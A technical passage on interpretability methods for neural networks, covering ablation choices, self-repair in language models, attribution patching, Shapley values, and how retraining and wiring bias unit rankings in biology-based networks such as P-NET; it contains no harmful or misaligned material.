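Zero ablation sets the hidden unit's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a data set. Resampling replaces it with the unit's activation on another case, usually one drawn at random.

In the example network, A and B are each 1 in half of cases, so both have a mean of 0.5. Mean ablation moves A up or down by 0.5 in every case, which changes y by 0.5. It moves B by the same amount, but B's outgoing weight is 0.5, so y changes by 0.25. Zero ablation of A leaves y unchanged when x1 = x2, because A is already 0, and lowers y by 1 when x1 and x2 differ, so the average change is 0.5, the same as for mean ablation of A.

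| Ablation of A | Change in y if x1 = x2 | Change in y if x1 ≠ x2 | Average size | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Zero | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resampling | 0 or +1 | 0 or −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average sizes agree only because A is 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half, so any constant from 0 to 1 is 0.5 away from it on average. The squared changes differ, and the changes from mean ablation average to zero if we keep their signs.

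The choice of ablation method matters much more for a unit with a large constant part. For the earlier unit, whose activation stays between 4.99 and 5.01 and whose outgoing weight is 20, zero ablation changes the next unit's input by about 100, while mean ablation changes it by at most 0.2. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation and resampling delete only the information that varies across the data set. These methods are therefore better for explaining why cases differ, but their results depend on which cases the data set includes. If it contains only tumours, mean ablation preserves whatever the tumours have in common.

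*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model, although zero ablation sounds most like removing a unit. An inactive ReLU unit does have an activation of 0, but ALVINN's activations ranged from −1 to 1, so 0 was halfway between the extremes. In a visible neural network, setting a unit to 0 need not represent a cell in which the process the unit is named after has stopped.

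We can also choose the other case deliberately. In DCell, for example, we could run a strain with a deletion and give one process the activation it has in a cell with no deletions. The amount of predicted growth that returns would measure how much of the predicted harm passes through that process. Language model researchers call this activation patching and do it with pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as a name.

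### Activations that no input produces

A replacement can also change the output just because it gives later units values that no input would produce. Suppose x1 and x2 are both on in the example network and we set h2 to 0. A becomes 2, although it is always 0 or 1 in the intact network. Now suppose the network also has a unit C = ReLU(A − 1.5) with an outgoing weight of 10. In the intact network, C is 0 for every input, so it never affects the output. But when we set h2 to 0, C rises to 0.5 and adds 5 to the output, so removing h2 changes y by 7 instead of 2.

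Resampling can still combine activations that each occur in real cases but never occur together. For example, if x1 and x2 are both off and we take h2 from a case where both are on, h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, so A is −2.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the loss of the unit's information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading replacement "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, their method, optimal ablation, replaces the unit's value with the constant that does the least damage on average. Any replacement that is independent of the input deletes the same information, so if one does more damage than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing. A randomly drawn replacement can't do less damage on average than the best constant, because its average damage is an average of the damage done by individual constants.

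Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small. Each sentence named two people and described one giving something to the other, and the model had to supply the recipient's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By their argument, most of the damage from the usual methods was therefore spoofing. They also compared each method's ranking of components with a ranking from activation patching, in which the replacement came from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

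In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. A likely reason is that many ReLU units in such networks are inactive for most inputs, so zero is a common activation and the mean is a rare one. It helps to check how a unit's activations are distributed before choosing a replacement value, and to test whether a different value changes the ranking.

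### When either of two units is enough

Ablating one unit at a time can miss important units, whatever value replaces the unit's activation. The cell described earlier grows if either of two processes, P and Q, works. With both activations at 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the predicted growth at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Single ablations would put P and Q at the bottom of the ranking, although growth depends entirely on them.

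Pairwise ablation detects this. Let d be the fall in the output after an ablation. The interaction between the two units is

I = d(P and Q) − d(P) − d(Q)

which is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 here. If the effects simply add up, I is 0. In the example network with x1 and x3 on, zeroing A costs 1, zeroing B costs 0.5, and zeroing both costs 1.5. If growth needs both P and Q, removing either one or both costs 1, so I = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. When the effects are falls in the output, a positive I is therefore a sign of backup, and a negative I is a sign that the units need each other or lie on the same route.

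A network with 1,000 hidden units has 499,500 pairs of units, so testing every pair takes about 500 times as many runs as testing every unit alone. Testing pairs can still miss cases where three units back each other up, because if any one of them is enough to do the job, removing the other two has no effect.

In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) compare removing one unit at a time to judging a firing squad in which two soldiers fire and either shot would kill. If we ask what would have happened without each soldier in turn, both seem innocent. They found the same structure in attention, the part of a language model that takes a weighted average of information from different words. Suppose two words carry the same information and have weights of 0.5 each. Suppressing one moves its weight to the other,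 so the average stays the same. They also proved that the gradient nearly vanishes in this situation, so gradient scores miss the words' importance too.

### Compensation in language models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how later layers respond when an earlier one is removed. They gave a Google DeepMind language model with 7 billion weights 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. In this kind of model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the model uses the final total to score every possible next word. The researchers could therefore separate a layer's direct contribution to the top word's score from the contributions of later layers. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded how the later contributions changed. In the middle of the network, these changes made up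 for about 70% of the lost score.

Part of the compensation came from later attention layers that contributed more than before. The rest came from later layers that normally lower the top word's score and now lowered it less. This second kind is not really backup, because no other unit replaces the missing contribution. If one unit adds 1 to the score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

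The model showed backup even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a suspected cause. Dropout switches off random units during training, which favours networks that can work without any one of them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, from several families of models and found that the rest of the model compensated. The compensation was partial on average and very erratic. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one text and larger than the head's original effect on another.

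Rushing and Nanda traced some of this compensation to normalisation. The model divides the running total by its size before computing the scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, of which a head contributes 0.5. If removing the head scales up the rest by 2%, the new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they regard the figure as rough.

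This part of the compensation is a side effect of the experiment, and it depends on what replaces the head's output. The researchers examined one head on the 2% of text where it contributed most. Normalisation scaled up the rest in 91% of cases with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's score even though the removed head had been contributing to it.

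Even when other units compensate for a removed one, ablation correctly measures how much the prediction changes without that unit, which is useful to somebody who wants to disable it. A small change doesn't mean the unit does nothing in the intact network. Rushing and Nanda expect partial compensation to leave the top of most rankings unchanged, because a few components matter far more than the rest, but components near a cutoff could end up on the wrong side of it.

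### Ablations in a single-cell model

In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) applied single and combined ablations to Geneformer, a network trained on the gene activity of about 100 million single cells. Geneformer isn't a visible neural network, so its units have no names, and Kendiukhov used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe each layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of 4,608. Features then got biological labels based on the genes most closely associated with them.

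The first experiment set 4,065 features in layer 5 to zero, one at a time, in 20 cells, and measured the change in the features of three later layers. It found 1,393,850 connections that were strong and consistent enough to count. The median feature had 284 of them, and 72 features had more than 1,000.

Of the 20 features with the most connections, eight had no biological label. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence that studies of labelled features alone are biased. Such studies would have missed these eight, but unlabelled features were no more common among these 20 than overall, where they made up 46%.

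The second experiment used eight groups of three related features, drawn from layers 0, 5 and 11. Kendiukhov removed the features in each group singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells, and computed

R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

where d is the standardised change in a feature of layer 17, and A, B and C are the three features removed. R averaged 0.59 for groups from a single biological pathway. The corresponding ratio for pairs, from an earlier test of 20 pairs, had a median of 0.74. Only seven of 5,000 measurements gave a three-way ratio clearly above 1. Kendiukhov concludes that the model is massively redundant and has no logical gates that need several features at once.

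That conclusion seems backwards. If either of two features is enough, removing one does nothing and removing both does a lot, so the ratio is above 1. If the later feature needs both, removing either one does as much damage as removing both, so the ratio is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the two features lie on the same route. Low ratios are therefore expected when features need each other or share a route, and a shared route is plausible here because each group spanned three layers. The features may well carry overlapping information, but the near absence of ratios above 1 is evidence against the kind of backup where either feature is enough.

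The ratios may not show any interaction. The measure d is Cohen's d, an average change divided by a standard deviation, but the paper doesn't specify which standard deviation. If it is that of the changes themselves, the d for independent effects combined is smaller than the sum of their separate values. For example, if two unrelated changes each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, together they have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Their combined d is then 1.41, and dividing it by 2, the sum of the separate values, gives a ratio of 0.71. With three such changes, the ratio is 0.58. These ratios are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59.

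Ablation results that describe a model accurately could still predict a cell's behaviour poorly. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated 120 well-labelled features of Geneformer and did similar experiments on a second single-cell model. He compared the predictions for 282,250 pairs of genes with experiments that suppressed genes in real cells. The predicted direction of the effect was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the correlation between predicted and measured effect sizes was only 0.04.

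### Averaging over many subsets

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) deals with backup by measuring a unit's effect in many partly ablated networks. Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the units in the set S work normally and the rest have their mean activations. Put the units in a random order and add them back one by one. The Shapley value of u is

average over all orders of v(units before u, and u) − v(units before u)

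The values of all the units add up to the difference between the full network's prediction and the fully ablated network's. In the example where either P or Q is enough, and a removed unit is set to 0, P raises the prediction by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second. Its value is the average, 0.5, and Q's is the same, whereas single ablation gave both 0.

However, if growth needs both processes, P adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so its value is again 0.5. Like conductance, the Shapley value divides credit and doesn't show whether losing P alone would stop growth or have no effect. Many of the subsets also leave out much of the network, so the average includes activations far from any that occur in normal use.

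The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because 20 units have about a million subsets and 50 have about 10¹⁵. In practice, one removes units in randomly sampled orders and stops each order once the network no longer works. If only the top few units matter, one can also stop sampling a unit once its estimate is clearly above or below the cutoff. *Neuron Shapley* reports that this made the calculation nearly ten times faster, and *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same shortcuts.

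### Estimating ablations from one gradient

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs by estimating every ablation from a gradient:

estimated effect = (r − u) × ∂y/∂u

One backward pass gives the gradients for all the units. If r is 0, the estimate is minus the gradient times the activation. It is exact for A and B in the example network because the output is a weighted sum of them. A visible neural network with a few thousand hidden units is usually small enough for exact ablation, so the saved computation matters mainly for large models or for testing many combinations.

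The estimate assumes that the slope at u stays the same all the way to r. Like gradient times activation, it therefore misses the effect when the output is saturated at u, and it can be far too large when u is just past a bend.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with exact results for connections in a language model and found a fairly weak relationship (R² = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which the paper takes as a sign that the estimates are too large by a factor of about two. But the slope mostly reflects the scatter, because an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, and an ordinary regression between two equally spread sets of numbers with that correlation also has a slope of 0.52.

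*AtP* (2024) identifies two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. When attention is saturated, the gradient is close to zero, and the remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after them. When positive and negative effects nearly cancel, the remedy is to leave out random parts of the backward pass so that the cancellation no longer hides the component.

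Two later papers try to correct the estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that most of the error comes from curvature and adds a second-order term, which for a single activation is half the curvature times (r − u)². That term can't help in a network made only of ReLUs with no squashing function on the output, because the curvature is zero except at the bends. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2, so exactly ablating a few well-chosen components could remove most of it.

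Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the main benchmark for these methods in *MIB*. They scored the connections in a language model, kept a fraction of the top-scoring ones, and replaced the signals on the others with signals from a paired prompt. They compared the altered model's behaviour with the full model's at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The benchmark score is the average gap, so 0 is best. They also trained a network to use a known set of connections and measured how often a method ranked one in that set above one outside it.

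| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known connections (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Same, gradient averaged between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Same, gradient averaged between the two activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
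| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Exact patching did much worse than its own approximation everywhere except on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it was run on too few examples because each one takes so long, and that removing connections separately may not predict the effect of removing many together. Averaging the gradient over several points helped a lot on one task, but on hard science questions with the larger Llama-3.1 model, plain attribution patching scored 0.18 and the two averaged versions scored 0.22 and 0.37. The low scores for whole components are partly due to the test, since keeping one component counts toward the limit as keeping all its outgoing connections.

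Edin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on this benchmark with a gradient designed to approximate removing several parts at once. They flatten the attention weights during the backward pass so that one word can no longer fully stand in for another. Their method also changes how gradients pass through normalisation and multiplication, so the improvement can't all be credited to handling backup.

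## How retraining and wiring change the ranking of hidden units

The scores and ablations described so far apply to one trained network. If we retrain the same structured network on the same data from different random starting weights, the resulting replicate may predict just as well but rank its hidden units differently. The wiring, which all replicates share, can also push the same units to the top of the ranking whatever the data contain. Both problems remain even if the score describes each network perfectly.

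### Two units with the same information

Suppose the example network had two pathways, B1 and B2, in place of B, each receiving only x3. The output would be

y = A + a·B1 + b·B2

and it would be the same as before for any a and b that add up to 0.5. One replicate might end up with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, and another with 0.05 and 0.45. The gradients for B1 and B2 are a and b, so across replicates the two scores have a correlation of −1, although every replicate computes the same function.

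Weight decay doesn't determine the split between B1 and B2. As with h3, the smallest possible penalty for a ReLU unit with one edge in and one edge out is twice its path product. For B1 and B2 together, the minimum is 2a + 2b, which equals 1 for every split in which neither weight is negative.

Fortelny and Bock (2020) found almost the same thing in a simulation, reported in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*. They trained a small network with two redundant hidden units repeatedly and scored the units with the small-perturbation method described earlier. Across replicates, the two units' scores had a correlation of −0.79.

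Redundancy also lowers each unit's score. B alone has a gradient of 0.5, but if B1 and B2 split its role equally, each has a gradient of 0.25. If a catalogue lists one process under five overlapping names, each name may get only a fifth of the process's score, and all five could rank below a less important process that is listed once.

### What dropout changes

Fortelny and Bock's remedy was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. In the simulation, 30% dropout changed the correlation between the two redundant units from −0.79 to 0.99.

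The example network shows why. Suppose training drops B1 and B2 independently with probability p, and scales up whatever remains so that the average signal stays the same. When x3 is on, the average squared error is

(0.5 − a − b)² + (a² + b²) · p/(1 − p)

The first term is the error of the average output, and the second is the variance that dropout adds. If B1 makes the whole contribution, a² + b² is 0.25. If the two contribute equally, it is 0.125, which halves the added variance. With dropout, training therefore favors the equal split in every replicate.

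Dropout also made the scores more reproducible on real data. Fortelny and Bock trained a network on the gene activity of 1,735 T cells to predict which ones they had stimulated through the T cell receptor, the molecule that T cells use to detect foreign material. The median correlation between the scores of two replicates rose from 0.737 without dropout to 0.912 with 10% dropout. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 0.984 to 0.982 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

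But dropout produces a different network, and the new ranking describes that network. It can't be used to tell which of two redundant units the original network relied on, or to identify the real mechanism, because a process that merely carries the same information is also ranked as important. The correlation of 0.99 means that the result is stable, but the data provided no basis for ranking one unit above the other. Dropout also affects ablation. When the two units share x3's contribution of 0.5 equally, removing B1 while x3 is on changes y by only 0.25.

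Averaging scores over many replicates trained without dropout treats redundant units much as dropout does, but without changing the networks. If the splits vary symmetrically around an equal split, B1 and B2 each average 0.25. The average may not describe any single network, but the spread around it shows which ranks depend on the starting weights. Averaging seems to me the better first step, and one can still add dropout afterwards.

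Fortelny and Bock also dropped inputs at random, but for a different purpose. In another simulation, three hidden units each received several informative genes and three others received only one. Ordinary training gave both groups similar scores, presumably because one informative gene was enough. With input dropout, the units with several informative genes scored clearly higher. This ranking is sensible if importance means the amount of evidence a unit receives, but input dropout also favours units with many connections.

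### P-NET, trained 50 more times

P-NET is the best-known case in which researchers later checked a published ranking by retraining. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it to distinguish 333 advanced, treatment-resistant prostate cancers from 680 primary ones. Each gene has a hidden unit with three inputs, which record whether the gene is mutated, has extra copies or is deleted. The next five layers represent Reactome pathways, from narrow to broad. The network has about 71,000 weights, whereas a fully connected network with the same units would have more than 270 million. P-NET scored 0.93 on the same scale as the T-cell network.

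They ranked the units in each layer by the absolute value of their DeepLIFT scores summed over the test cases. Several genes already linked to advanced prostate cancer ranked near the top, including *AR* and *TP53*. *MDM4* also ranked highly, which was less expected. When they disabled *MDM4* in four prostate cancer cell lines, the cells' viability fell by about 50–80%. The ranking led to a successful experiment, but we can't tell from one success how many of the other highly ranked genes would pass the same test.

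That ranking came from a single set of starting weights. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, trained P-NET 50 more times on the same data. The replicates predicted about as well as the original. Many units kept similar scores, but a significant number did not, and in each of the last two layers the original network's top unit ranked second in the replicates. Because the starting weights are arbitrary, there is no reason to trust the original scores more than those of any replicate.

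DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained it 51 times and scored its units on 97 compounds that had been active in a test of mitochondrial toxicity. The correlation between two replicates' scores ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. The strong negative correlations are unexpected, because unrelated rankings would give a correlation near zero. The signs of the scores may have flipped between replicates, since the sign of a hidden unit is often arbitrary. If so, comparing absolute scores would remove some of the instability.

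Of the 25 biology-based models that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, only one included replicate networks, and only DTox included a comparison with networks trained on shuffled labels.

### Training on data with nothing to find

Replicates can also agree because of the network's wiring rather than the data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on two kinds of artificial data to find out how much of its ranking came from its wiring.

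In the first kind, called control inputs, they marked every gene as mutated and amplified in metastatic cancers and as normal in all other cancers. Every gene then predicted the label perfectly, so all genes and pathways were equally informative. The units still received clearly different scores, and the differences were much the same in every replicate.

In the second kind, they kept the real genetic data but assigned the labels at random. The networks had nothing real to learn and did no better than guessing on new cases. The scores were again reproducible across replicates and about as large as those from the real labels. Their correlation with the real scores was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the control inputs. Two laboratories that trained P-NET on meaningless labels could therefore get similar lists of top pathways and mistake the agreement for confirmation.

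A simulation by Fortelny and Bock shows how wiring can change the ranking. Two units in an upper layer received signals from two and eight lower units respectively, and all the inputs predicted the output equally well. The unit with eight connections, the hub, got the higher score. To see why, suppose every lower unit has an activation of 1 for one label and 0 for the other, and all the edge weights start at the same small value w. The upper units then have totals of 2w and 8w, so the hub starts with four times the influence on the output. The gradient that adjusts each upper unit's outgoing weight is proportional to that unit's activation, so without a squashing function the hub's outgoing weight also grows four times as fast at first. By the time the predictions are right and training slows down, the hub has most of the influence on the output.

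Something similar can happen when the labels are shuffled, because a unit that receives signals from more genes has more accidental patterns it can use to fit them.

### Why counting direct connections was not enough

Elmarakeby and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They counted each unit's direct incoming and outgoing connections and called the total its degree. If a unit's degree was more than five standard deviations above the mean, they divided the unit's score by its degree.

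This correction leaves almost every unit unchanged, because fewer than 4% of the numbers in any set can lie that far above the mean. It also takes effect abruptly. If the mean and standard deviation were both 10, a unit with 60 connections would keep its full score, while a unit with 61 would keep 1/61 of its score.

A more basic difficulty is that a unit's direct connections don't show how much information reaches it. Suppose a broad pathway has one outgoing edge and receives signals from two narrower pathways, each of which collects 100 genes, with no overlap. Its degree is 3, but it draws on 200 genes. A small pathway that receives 20 genes directly and has one outgoing edge has a degree of 21. If scores were proportional to the number of genes, the broad pathway would score 10 times as high as the small one. Dividing by degree would increase that ratio to 70.

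Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that P-NET's scores, even after the correction, correlated strongly with two measures based on the whole network, reachability and betweenness. Reachability is the number of units from which a signal can reach a given unit. Betweenness depends on how many of the shortest paths between other units pass through that unit. The scores correlated less strongly with degree.

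Reachability can't explain the ranking of individual genes, though, because every gene unit in P-NET has exactly three inputs and therefore the same reachability. A gene's score on shuffled labels may depend partly on how often the gene is altered, since a gene altered in hundreds of tumours gives the network more examples to fit than a gene altered in two. Shuffling the labels preserves this difference, while the control inputs remove it. That may be one reason the shuffled-label scores were closer to the real ones, and it means they measure more than wiring.

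### Subtracting the control score

Esser-Skala and Fortelny corrected the ranking by subtraction. They put the scores from the real and shuffled labels on a common scale, averaged each unit's scores over the replicates, and calculated

corrected score = score with real labels − score with shuffled labels

*AR*, the gene for the receptor through which male hormones stimulate prostate cancer, had a large positive corrected score, and the score for *MDM4* was also positive. The score for *TP53* was negative. The paper attributes the high original rank of *TP53* to network bias, noting that this gene has many functions and is known to distort such analyses.

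I would be careful with the result for *TP53*. Elmarakeby and colleagues list it among the known drivers of prostate cancer, and in their own experiments a drug blocking *MDM4* worked better in cells with normal *TP53* than in cells with a mutated copy. The method also gives the real and control scores the same overall distribution before subtracting, so the differences average zero, and some units would score negative even if every unit mattered more with the real labels.

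A unit can also be both well connected and important. In the T-cell network, ZAP70, an enzyme that helps pass on the receptor's signal, sits close to the output. It got the highest possible score on both the real data and the control inputs, so Fortelny and Bock's subtraction left it out of their list of significant regulators, although it belongs to the process they were studying.

Subtraction assumes that the effects of the wiring and the data add up. If the wiring multiplies the effect of the data instead, the hub still comes out ahead:

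| | Unit with few connections | Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Control score | 1 | 4 |
| Real score if the data add 2 to the control score | 3 | 6 |
| Real score − control score | 2 | 2 |
| Real score if the data multiply the control score by 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Real score − control score | 2 | 8 |
| Real score ÷ control score | 3 | 3 |

A hub's weights grow faster during training, which suggests that the effect is at least partly multiplicative. Dividing by the control score also has a weakness, because the ratio becomes very large when that score is near zero.

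The correction also assumes that wiring has the same effect with real labels as with random ones. The two sets of artificial data suggest otherwise, since perfectly predictable and unpredictable labels gave different scores with the same wiring. Real labels fall somewhere between the two in predictability.

To test the correction, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET to predict metastasis in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, with 717 to 1,668 tumours for each. The correlations between the scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 afterwards. They conclude that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer.

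They probably are, but a lower correlation doesn't make a score correct. Suppose two sets of scores each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.7. Subtracting unrelated random numbers, also with a variance of 1, from each set lowers the correlation to 0.35. The control scores were reproducible, so they were not pure noise. However, the published description doesn't specify whether each replicate received a new shuffle of the labels. If all the replicates shared one shuffle, the scores could partly reproduce its accidental patterns. It is also unclear how low the correlation should be, because different cancers may spread by some of the same processes.

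Simulated data offer a better test because the right answer is known. Fortelny and Bock also trained the network on simulated data in which both of the lower units feeding the less connected upper unit carried a signal, but only a minority of those feeding the hub did. Subtracting the scores obtained with control inputs correctly separated the effect of the data from the effect of the wiring. This is evidence for the method, although the network had only 12 hidden units.

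Fortelny and Bock also tested each difference for statistical significance by comparing 42 replicates trained on real data with 42 trained on control inputs. A small p-value means that the difference is unlikely to come from the random starting weights, not that it would appear again in a new sample of cells. Training more replicates would make the p-value smaller for any unit with a true difference, however slight, without adding any data.

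### Comparisons with random wiring

Researchers usually support a ranking by showing that it contains genes already known to matter. Fortelny and Bock tested how much this proves by randomly shuffling the edges of their T-cell network while keeping its overall structure. The shuffled networks generally predicted less well, but before any subtraction, their rankings contained about as many known regulators of T-cell signalling as the real network's ranking did. A match with known biology is therefore weak evidence for a ranking unless rankings from shuffled networks match less well.

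After subtraction, the real network was among those with the strongest match, and the shuffled networks that matched equally well closely resembled it. This is better evidence that the real network's particular connections contributed to the match.

Few groups make such comparisons. Of the 86 papers that Selby and colleagues reviewed, 54 compared their model with a neural network that had no biological structure, but only 22 compared it with another biologically structured network. Selby and colleagues also warn that with small data sets, interpretations can depend on which cases are in the training set. Retraining on a fixed set of cases, as in the P-NET study, doesn't measure this dependence.

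Results on how random wiring affects accuracy are mixed, like those mentioned at the start. Selby and colleagues describe a reanalysis that reproduced P-NET's results and found that random connections clearly reduced its performance. The developers of DrugCell, a descendant of DCell that predicts how cancer cells respond to drugs, found that their network did about as well as an uninterpretable one with the same depth and sparsity. Selby and colleagues consider such studies still insufficient and judge that nobody has conclusively shown that the activations of the named units reflect both the data and the biological plan. They also note that few papers test whether the choice of pathway database changes the results.

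Random wiring can be an unfair control if it changes more than which units are connected. A stricter version keeps each unit's number of incoming and outgoing edges, so hubs remain hubs but connect to different units. One builds it by repeatedly picking two edges, say from P to Q and from R to S, and replacing them with edges from P to S and from R to Q.

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks wired according to a connectome, a map of the connections between an animal's neurons, with rewired versions. The real wiring had a strong advantage when training started from previously saved weights, but the difference in error vanished when both kinds of network started from the same random initialisation. A further comparison used five rewired networks that kept each unit's number of connections. The average errors were 0.5155 for the real wiring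 and 0.5172 for the rewired networks, with a spread of about 0.006 in each. The study measured performance and activity, not the importance of units, but rewiring that preserves the number of connections would also be a suitable control for rankings. If a pathway keeps its high score after all its partners have changed, the score probably comes from its number of connections.

### Hubs and disagreements in recent studies

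How much hubs benefit also depends on the score. In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network on 1,222 breast cancer samples and a map of associations between proteins. In this network, each gene repeatedly combines its own value with those of its neighbours, using the same learned weights everywhere. Higgins and colleagues then ranked genes by how strongly attributions concentrated in each gene's neighbourhood.

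With integrated gradients, the rank correlation between this hub score and a gene's number of connections (its degree) was 0.72. When Higgins and colleagues removed the part of the score that a linear fit to the logarithm of degree could explain, the well-known breast cancer gene *BRCA1* fell from rank 900 to rank 2,037. Hub scores based on the raw gradient had almost no linear relationship with degree.

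They then combined the rankings from several methods and reported that this consensus greatly reduced the bias toward hubs. Degree did explain less of the variance in the consensus scores (2.3%) than in the integrated gradients scores (19.6%). But the rank correlation with degree was 0.69 for the basic consensus and 0.79 for a version with tuned weights. Rank correlation is the more relevant measure for a ranking, and by that measure the tuned consensus depends on degree more than integrated gradients does. *TP53* stayed in fifth place after the straight-line correction, but that correction can leave a strong curved relationship.

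Higgins and colleagues recommend degree-matched controls, which would compare each gene with others that have a similar number of connections. This avoids assuming the shape of the relationship. It may not work for the largest hubs, because few genes match them.

Two networks built from the same pathway database can also produce different rankings. In *TRAPS*, Banik, Ghafoor and colleagues (2026) trained three pathway-based architectures on 2,622 patients with five types of cancer. The networks predicted whether each patient had received targeted drugs, received radiation and survived for at least six months. The researchers tested every architecture on the same cases over five splits of the data, and most differences in accuracy were too small to distinguish from chance. One architecture, GraphPath, had scored 0.92 for targeted drugs in prostate cancer on a single split, but it averaged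 0.79 over the five.

Banik and colleagues compared the pathway rankings of GraphPath and BINN, whose layers follow the Reactome hierarchy as P-NET's do. Both networks gave high importance to "ERK/MAPK Targets", a pathway involved in cell growth. Their rankings differed more for pathways involved in cell death and metabolism. BINN's scores were gradient times input, while GraphPath's came from its attention weights, so the differences in ranking could come from the scoring methods or from the networks.

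The standard for agreement was also very loose. Banik and colleagues rescaled each set of scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted a pathway as convergent if its two scores differed by less than 0.5. If the two sets of scores were unrelated and spread evenly over that range, a pathway would meet this cutoff 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the cutoff is only a rule of thumb for choosing pathways to examine.

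Some of the agreement also comes from networks that had learned very little. For targeted drugs in lung cancer, one of the cases where both rankings favoured "ERK/MAPK Targets", BINN scored 0.54 and GraphPath 0.49, both close to guessing. P-NET's results on shuffled labels show that a network can produce a stable ranking without learning anything real, so networks might agree only because they share a pathway database. The agreement on survival in head and neck cancer is more credible because the two networks scored 0.70 and 0.67, though GraphPath's 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 0.86.

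## Why one score per input or unit cannot show an interaction

Even if every replicate network agrees on a ranking and the wiring gives no unit an unfair advantage, the ranking has only one number for each input or unit, whereas an interaction involves at least two inputs. Liu, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*, mention that the drugs phenelzine and fluoxetine may cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction, when taken together. If both drugs score highly in a network that predicts this reaction, the scores don't show whether each drug can cause it alone or only the combination can.

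### Splitting the output into main effects and interactions

To see what a single score leaves out, we can split the output into a constant, a main effect for each input and an interaction for each group of inputs:

y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + interactions of three or more inputs

In *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, Owen and Prieur (2016) build the terms one at a time. The constant f₀ is the average output. The main effect fᵢ is the average output for a given value of xᵢ, minus f₀. The pairwise interaction fᵢⱼ is the average output for given values of xᵢ and xⱼ, minus f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ. Terms for larger groups follow the same pattern. If the inputs vary independently, every term except the constant averages to zero over each of its own inputs, and only one set of terms has this property. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity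 analysis* (2023) credits this result to Hoeffding (1948) and Efron and Stein (1981).

The average output of the example network is 0.75. Like the switches on the staircase, x1 and x2 have no main effects. Turning x3 on raises the average from 0.5 to 1. The rest of the output is the interaction between x1 and x2:

| Term | Formula | Values | Variance | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
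| Main effect of x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
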